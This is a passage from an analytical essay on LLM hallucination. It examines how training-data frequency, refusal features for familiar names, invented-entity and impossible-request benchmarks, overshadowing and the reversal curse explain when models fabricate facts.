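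Retrieval failure complicates this division, because a model can store a fact and fail to recall it without hiding anything. Alexander's main argument also doesn't depend on the deception claim, because a model can be guessing whether or not its network has features that look like those of a lie.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A 2025 Anthropic study suggests a more specific explanation of when language models decline. It traced how features inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. Some features push the model towards answering that it can't help, and these are active by default when someone asks a question. Other features respond to well-known names and suppress the refusal. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the known-name features were active and the model answered. For Michael Batkin, an invented person, they were inactive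 and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, reports related features in Google's Gemma models. Some features were active for entities that the model could recall facts about, and others for entities that it couldn't. Strengthening either type changed whether the model declined to answer. The researchers found the features in pretrained models, but the same features also influenced refusals in the chat versions, which suggests that post-training made use of an existing signal.

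If unfamiliar names produce a common internal signal, that would help explain the control experiment with "I don't know" labels. Fine-tuning can connect the signal to declining, but when the labels aren't matched to familiarity, the signal doesn't consistently occur with them.

The signal also exists in newer models, but it may be harder to use. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for it in the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature ranked a random known entity above a random unknown one about 81 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. A simple classifier that used the network's activity directly scored about 89 percent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Strengthening or weakening the single feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. A feature can therefore predict well whether a model has learned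 about a subject without controlling the model's refusals.

### Names that are familiar but little known

If a familiar name is enough to switch off the refusal, a model may be most likely to invent details about people whose names it has seen often enough to recognize, but whose particulars it hasn't learned. It would decline to answer about someone it had never read about and give correct answers about someone famous.

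The fabrication rate over all questions is

share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

This table uses made-up numbers to show how the product can peak in the middle:

| Subject | Answered | Wrong when answered | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Familiar name, few known facts | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Well known | 100% | 5% | 5% |

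The share of answers that are wrong falls steadily as mentions increase, as the frequency account predicts. The fabrication rate across all questions has a peak because the model's willingness to answer rises at a lower number of mentions than its accuracy does. If the model answered every question, the rate would instead be highest for the least familiar subjects. Studies that don't let a model decline therefore can't test the prediction of a peak.

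In one example from Anthropic's study, the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave a famous paper that he hadn't written. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model apparently couldn't retrieve any of his papers. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, it declined to answer.

The best numerical evidence that a familiar name makes a model more likely to answer, even when it hasn't learned the detail, comes from a legal study by Dahl and colleagues. GPT-4 fabricated citations most often for Supreme Court cases because it declined far more often for lower courts. The model may often be familiar with a Supreme Court case's name without having learned its citation. But the study didn't measure familiarity, and the model might also have learned to be cautious about district courts in general. Most of the study's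 other tasks didn't show this pattern.

A proper test would ask about invented, rare, moderately known and famous subjects of the same kind, allow the model to decline to answer, and count wrong answers as a share of all questions. The kinds of fact would also have to be equally easy to guess, because differences in base rates could otherwise create a false peak in the rate of wrong answers.

### Questions about things that don't exist

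Invented subjects are the extreme case of rarely mentioned ones, because a model can't have learned anything about them. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any combination that appeared in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

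Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters fabricated an average of 16.2 percent of their responses when asked whether something existed, and 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. Jung and Gonen attribute this gap to the question, since asking what something means implies that it exists. A language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and any response that didn't decline counted as a fabrication.

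Fabrication rates differ widely between the models in this average. This table gives the rates for a smaller set of invented names, such as those of events, and includes two models outside the original six.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
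| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

The type of question clearly affected whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made up an answer. The model nearly always declined to confirm that an invented event existed, but usually supplied a place when asked where the event had happened. Llama showed no such effect. Gemini treated invented names as real at about the same rate whatever it was asked, but its rate for invented terms rose from 3 percent when asked whether the term existed to 35 percent when asked what it meant.

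The invented terms themselves may explain part of the gap on questions about meaning. For example, a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole has interpreted the words sensibly, but the benchmark counts this as a fabrication. Questions about dates and places don't have this problem, so the high rates for Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b on those questions are better evidence that models accept the premise of a question.

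Larger models weren't consistently more cautious. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about where an invented event took place fell from 33 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 16 percent at 14 billion, then rose to 43 percent at 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from 4 percent at 8 billion parameters to 36 percent at 70 billion.

Declining didn't always prevent fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which the model had declined to answer and found that 17 percent still contained false information, usually after the model had moved on to a related subject.

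Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with real ones that were rare (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, how often models declined for invented concepts correlated strongly with how often they declined for rare ones (0.755) and only weakly with how often they declined for common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones to study how models behave.

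This correlation can't settle whether fabrication peaks at middling familiarity. Models and questions with more refusals for invented concepts also tend to have more for rare ones, but the refusal rates for the two could still be quite different. A model could decline 90 percent of questions about invented concepts and 50 percent about rare ones, and the correlation could still be strong. Refusal rates also don't measure how often models are wrong, because an answer about a rare real concept may be correct, while any answer about an invented one is wrong.

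The models that declined most often when asked about invented concepts also tended to decline more often when asked about common ones. Some of their apparent skill at spotting unknown subjects may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

### Impossible requests and plausible packages

A model can have reason to decline a programming request because it conflicts with something the model has learned, or because it concerns something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked for plausible but non-existent packages or features. They also wrote 91 similar but possible requests to check whether models refused too often.

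Seventeen open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters answered 54 percent of the impossible requests with fabrications and refused 31 percent. Most of the remaining responses were sensible, such as correcting a misspelled name. The table shows how the fabrication rate varied with model size.

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but non-existent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
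|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models have probably learned more about which problems are impossible, so they have more reasons to refuse them. But nothing in the training text contradicts an invented package. To refuse, the model has to respond to its lack of information about the package, whose name may look familiar because it combines familiar parts. In response to a request for dotenv-vault-lite, an invented JavaScript package that supposedly loads settings from a file, 16 of the 17 models made up details. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied installation instructions, options and a security tip.

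The comparison by size also mixes models from different developers and years. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models share a training recipe, so they make a cleaner comparison. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions had the same overall fabrication rate, 46 percent. MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters, had a fabrication rate of 31 percent on non-existent packages and features. That was much better than the other large models, so poor performance on these requests isn't inevitable. The study didn't include the leading closed models.

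In 1,547 responses to requests that could be fulfilled, the models wrongly refused only once. A developer could therefore make such a model considerably more cautious without depriving users of many useful answers, provided that most of the extra refusals were warranted.

A model can express doubt and still supply an invented detail. In about a fifth of the fabrications, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as a stage in learning, in which a model can notice a problem but has not yet learned to refuse because of it. Their evidence for this sequence is indirect because it comes from comparing different models, and their automatic judge agreed with human labels for this kind of behaviour only 67 percent of the time.

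The wording of a request also mattered. Models fabricated in 64 percent of cases when asked for an example for internal documentation, and in 43 to 44 percent when the request was a casual question or came from someone learning the language. This difference remained after Dasu and colleagues accounted for the type of request. Presenting a request as routine work seems to imply that the package exists, much as asking where an event took place implies that it happened.

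## When does frequency fail to predict fabrication?

A model can fabricate less about obscure subjects than about better-known ones because it declines to answer more often. But frequency also predicts fabrication poorly in some tests where the model had to answer, and in others where it had already correctly answered a question about the same fact.

### Codes for common medical concepts

SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary for medical records that gives each disorder, procedure or finding a number. Pneumonia, for example, is 233604007. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the number of each. The prompt required a number for every phrase, so refusals can't explain the results.

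The researchers used commercial software to count how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this count and the share of nonexistent codes was −0.039, so frequency accounted for only about 0.15 percent of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase made no significant difference either.

A defender of the frequency account can reply that these counts measure the wrong thing. The model has to learn the link between a concept and its code, which presumably appears mostly in code lists and technical documents. Doctors write "pneumonia", not 233604007, so a concept can come up in nearly every hospital record even though few texts give its code.

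The phrases with the most invented codes support this reply. Most were short abbreviations, many for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. GPT-5.2 often answered with codes from other vocabularies, such as LOINC, which covers laboratory tests. For MCV, it sometimes gave a correct LOINC code. In its training text, LOINC codes may well appear next to these abbreviations more often than SNOMED CT codes do.

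The correlation also covers only codes that don't exist, which are a minority of the errors:

| Model | Right code | Real but wrong code | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

If the models gave more right codes for frequent concepts and more real but wrong ones for rare concepts, the correlation wouldn't show it. Some of the "wrong" codes may be reasonable alternatives, because most of the reference answers came from the company's own software. The correlation also measures a straight-line relationship. If each doubling of the count helps equally, as it roughly does with citations, a correlation with raw counts will be weak. Born and colleagues don't mention using logarithms.

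Frequency should matter more when the codes are arbitrary, because a model that hasn't memorised a code has little else to go on. Nothing about pneumonia, for example, suggests the digits 233604007. The arbitrariness of the codes is therefore a less convincing explanation for the result.

Invented codes were slightly more common for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09, perhaps because general codes appear more often in training text. The study is good evidence that frequency in hospital records is a poor proxy for frequency in training text. Testing the account itself would require counting how often each code appears beside its term in an open model's training text.

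### Choosing the wrong scientist

A second challenge is that models make errors about facts they seem to have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA. Its main part has 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein.

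The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. This table gives results for the settings with little or no reasoning before the answer. The third column is the share of wrong choices for which the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Wrong choices | Both separate answers right | Wrong when the wrong candidate was more famous | Wrong otherwise |
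|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 55% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 61% | 17% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 58% | 9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The third column probably overstates the models' knowledge. The two separate questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. If Claude guessed at random on each fact it lacked, luck would account for roughly three fifths of its errors in that column, and about two fifths would remain.

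More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 24 to 6 percent and DeepSeek's from 37 to 11 percent, but it hardly helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models could compare the facts, and none was wrong more than 3.4 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theory in which frequent associations win over the condition in the question. A cue in the prompt, such as "special relativity", brings up a relation that the model has learned, such as who formulated it. Each pairing of a cue and a relation starts with a weight equal to its frequency in the training text, and the rest of the prompt can raise or lower that weight by a factor of at most B. It follows that

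odds of following the shortcut ≥ (frequency of shortcut pairings / frequency of correct pairings) / B²

Suppose the training text links special relativity to Einstein 100 times as often as it contains statements that rule him out. If B is 5, the odds are at least 4 to 1 that the model names Einstein, even when the question asks for someone who did *not* formulate the theory.

The main theorem assumes that the prompt favours neither candidate, so the more frequent pairing wins almost by definition. The version with B is more realistic, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure B or any training frequencies. They also say their results don't show that frequency is the only cause of each error.

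Hu and colleagues found that models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. This held in all eight settings, with fame scored from Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. If models simply preferred names they had seen more often, they would have erred more in these cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that models favor a scientist's name because of its link to a particular attribute, such as an award or a university.

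Another explanation fits the frequency account quite well. To rule out Einstein, the model needs to have learned that he won the Nobel Prize, and it is more likely to have learned such a fact about a famous person. When a model got only one of the two separate questions right, it chose the wrong scientist more often if the question it missed was about that scientist. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 46 percent in that case and 32 percent when it missed the other question. Fame could therefore make a model more inclined to choose the wrong candidate, but also more likely to have learned the fact that rules that candidate out.

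But a theory that allows fame to work in both directions is hard to refute without counts of the specific links. Even with those counts, the frequency account would struggle to explain any errors in the third column that aren't due to lucky answers, because it attributes fabrication to facts the model failed to learn or can't recall. In those cases the model could recall the facts but didn't use them. It is uncertain how far this applies to invented biographies, because the test offers only two names and Hu and colleagues did not study open-ended fabrication.

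### Right with one wording, wrong with another

The wording of a question can also decide whether a model recalls a fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that Llama 2 7B got right with one wording and wrong with another. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When asked what Barrow's professional field was, it replied that this was unclear from the biographical information.

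The researchers sorted about 200 wrong answers by type and by the subject's Wikipedia page views over a year:

| Page views | Wrong entity | Uncertain | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000–1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The mix of error types is nearly the same at every level of popularity. This is compatible with the first claim, which is about how often models err. The paper is inconsistent about that rate. Its main text reports a weak link between low popularity and more errors, but its appendix reports no significant relation.

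The selection of facts also hides some of the effect that the account predicts, because it leaves out every fact that the model got wrong with all wordings. Those are the facts the model is least likely to have learned. Some of the "known" facts may also be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues class a prediction as guesswork if it appears for only one wording, and by that standard a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

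Jiang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate states to get a provisional answer at each layer. At the layer where the right answer ranked first most often, it did so in 31 percent of failed cases and 78 percent of successful ones. In most failures, then, the right answer never ranked first, though in some it did and later layers suppressed it.

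A refined version of the technique often detected the wrong answer from the earliest layers, before the network had finished processing the question. A guess based on the question's wording would appear this early, because the model doesn't need information about Barrow to give a common answer, as it does to answer "mathematics". Such guessing would support the second claim, but Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong answers were common ones.

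The result is still a limit on the frequency account. The number of times the training text gives Barrow's profession is the same for both wordings, so it can't explain why one works and the other doesn't.

### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

In the cases so far, frequency fails to prevent an error, but it can also cause one. Suppose New York is the answer in many training examples about where an event happened, and Barcelona is the answer in a few similar ones. A model may then answer "New York" to the Barcelona questions too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

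They fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one answer was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then divided how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. For questions about places, as the common answer went from 10 to 100 times as common, this rate rose from 51 to 74 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 30 to 60 percent for the much smaller Pythia-410M.

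Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted a formula to such results:

R = α log(P / P₀)

R is the overshadowing rate, P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, about seven percentage points for Llama 2 in the example above. With constants fitted to models trained on random token sequences, the formula predicted the rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8 percent. The formula must stop holding once a model always gives the common answer, because R can't rise any further. Llama 2 reached 100 percent on random sequences at a ratio of 100 to 1.

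Defenders of the frequency account can reply that overshadowing is a base-rate guess about too broad a category. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe it as a prediction from the words the questions share, with too little influence from the words that distinguish them. If a model ignored the distinguishing words completely, R would be 100 percent. R was 51 to 74 percent, so those words still had some effect.

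This reply is right about the content of the errors, but the first claim needs a change. It refers to how often the training text mentions something, whereas here the number of competing statements matters too. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) even calls this relative popularity the fundamental cause of overshadowing. A fact can have thousands of mentions and still lose. OLMo, asked for outstanding black scientists, named several people who weren't black, although its training corpus had 15,204 mentions of the combination in the question, against 120,650 of the more common one. (These are a few selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens.)

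To separate the two influences, an experiment has to add common statements while keeping the number of rare ones fixed. If the total number of statements is fixed instead, a higher ratio of common to rare statements also means fewer rare ones, and the simple version of the first claim would predict more errors anyway.

Other evidence suggests that models have often learned the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues ran each question twice, the second time with the overshadowed words hidden, and scored each answer by

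log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question with words hidden)

This favours answers that depend on the hidden words. It raised Llama's accuracy on one set of questions about time from 41 to 65 percent without retraining. Part of the gain may come from avoiding the common answer, but the method only changes how the model picks its words, so it can't add facts to the model.

The length of the prompt also matters. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0 percent chance that the cat was alive. When the description of the box was longer, it gave 50 percent, which is the answer to the original puzzle, where the cat starts out alive. This is only one example, but both prompts included the decisive fact that the cat was dead, so how often something appears in the training text can't explain the difference.

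Both papers report more overshadowing in larger models, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. The evidence within a single model family is modest. On random sequences, the average overshadowing rate for the Pythia models hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters (77 to 79 percent) and was 82 percent at 2.8 billion. These tests also involve almost identical statements that compete with each other, while many rare facts in ordinary text have no such close competitor.

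### Falsehoods that people often repeat

A model can also give a false answer because its training text contains that answer many times. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that these false answers appear frequently in training data. The best model tested in *TruthfulQA* was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

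This fits the frequency account if we count the texts that give each answer separately. In the earlier formula, the base rates count as 20 extra mentions. If 40 texts give a false answer, 10 give the true one, and both answers have negligible base rates, the model gives the false answer a probability of 57 percent (40/70) and the true one 14 percent (10/70). More text makes matters worse if most of it repeats the mistake.

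The model presents these false details as fact, but it isn't inventing them to fill a gap, so they are weak evidence of what it does when the training text lacks the information. The trend with size comes from models of GPT-3's generation and may not hold for current ones. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the question of whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. If they do, more capable models should now do better on them.

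### Obscure facts about famous people

Sometimes the person is famous and only the fact is obscure. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It failed 21 percent of the time, though these are some of the most written-about people in the world. Entity frequency puts all these questions in the easiest group, but fact frequency doesn't, because most articles about an actor probably don't name his mother. Fabrication is also likely on such questions, because a familiar name can keep a model from declining to answer.

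The researchers then reversed the 1,573 questions that GPT-4 had got right, asking for the child of each parent. GPT-4 answered only 33 percent correctly. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, which would lower this figure. However, the first Llama models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

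The number of documents that mention both Cruise and Pfeiffer can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever of them the question is about. Entity frequency does predict it, since the harder question is about the less famous person.

Experiments with fictional celebrities show that fame is not the whole explanation. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a training set in which some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. Neither the person nor the film is famous, yet models that learned a fact in one order failed when asked about it in the other. Next-token prediction trains a model to predict later words from earlier ones, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to this training objective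 and reports that GLM, a family of models trained to fill in blanks, is more robust.

Counting statements in the same order as the question would therefore predict errors better than counting joint mentions. But these experiments measure all failures to give the right answer, including "I don't know" as well as invented names, so they show where a model lacks usable knowledge more clearly than where it fabricates.

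### Fabrications that aren't plausible

If models fill gaps with typical values, absurd inventions should be rare, but the medical codes are a partial exception. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. Almost all the nonexistent codes broke the format rules, nearly always because this digit was wrong. (The paper's conclusion gives the share that broke the rules as about a third, but its detailed results imply more than 95 percent.) A random last digit would be wrong nine times out of ten, so the models don't seem to have calculated the check digit.

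No real code can look like this, so these inventions have a base rate of zero. Yet few readers would notice, because the codes broadly resemble real ones. The models seem to have learned what the parts of a code look like without learning the rule that connects them. The made-up composer who began teaching at eleven has the same flaw, since each detail is ordinary but the combination is impossible.

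In other examples, the answer is obviously wrong. For the blood test MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code for the size of a tumour. OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, in a list of female AI scientists. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un".

Kim is a typical answer for famous people in North Korea, but an absurd one for singers. LeCun and Bengio are likewise typical AI scientists. These answers count against the idea that a model always uses the narrowest kind that the question identifies. They are still consistent with a weaker version of the second claim, that the detail is typical of some kind the question brings up, though not necessarily the right one. This version is harder to test, for the same reason that name cues make the claim vague. Researchers also picked these examples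 as illustrations, so it is unclear how common such answers are.

### Better counts or another mechanism

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether a perfect count of the training text would have predicted them.

| Failure | What a better count would measure | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Invented medical codes | How often a code appears beside its term | Unknown until someone counts |
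| Repeated falsehoods | Statements of each competing answer | Little |
| Obscure facts about famous people | Mentions of the fact, not the person | Little |
| Reversed questions | Statements in the order of the question | Why models don't reverse a fact they have learned |
| Overshadowing | The ratio of competing statements | Why a longer prompt makes it worse |
| Errors that depend on wording | Nothing that differs between the wordings | Why recall fails for one of them |
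| The wrong scientist | Links between each scientist and each attribute | Why models don't use facts they can recall |

The first three cases mainly require a better measure of frequency. Reversed questions and overshadowing also require an account of how models learn and use what they read. In the last two, the main problem is retrieving or applying a fact, and more precise counts would help only slightly. GPT-4o's ability to recognise author teams that it couldn't name may belong with these two, at least where it had stored the team.

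The same model can make all of these errors, so we can't tell what caused a fabrication about an obscure person from the fabrication alone. Asking for the fact in several wordings and in both directions would help. If some versions of the question consistently produce the right answer, and guessing from the person's name or choosing a common answer doesn't explain it, the model has probably learned the fact but failed to retrieve it for the other versions. If no version produces the right answer, the training text may have mentioned the fact too rarely for the model to learn it, but the results would be the same if the model had learned the fact and none of the questions retrieved it.
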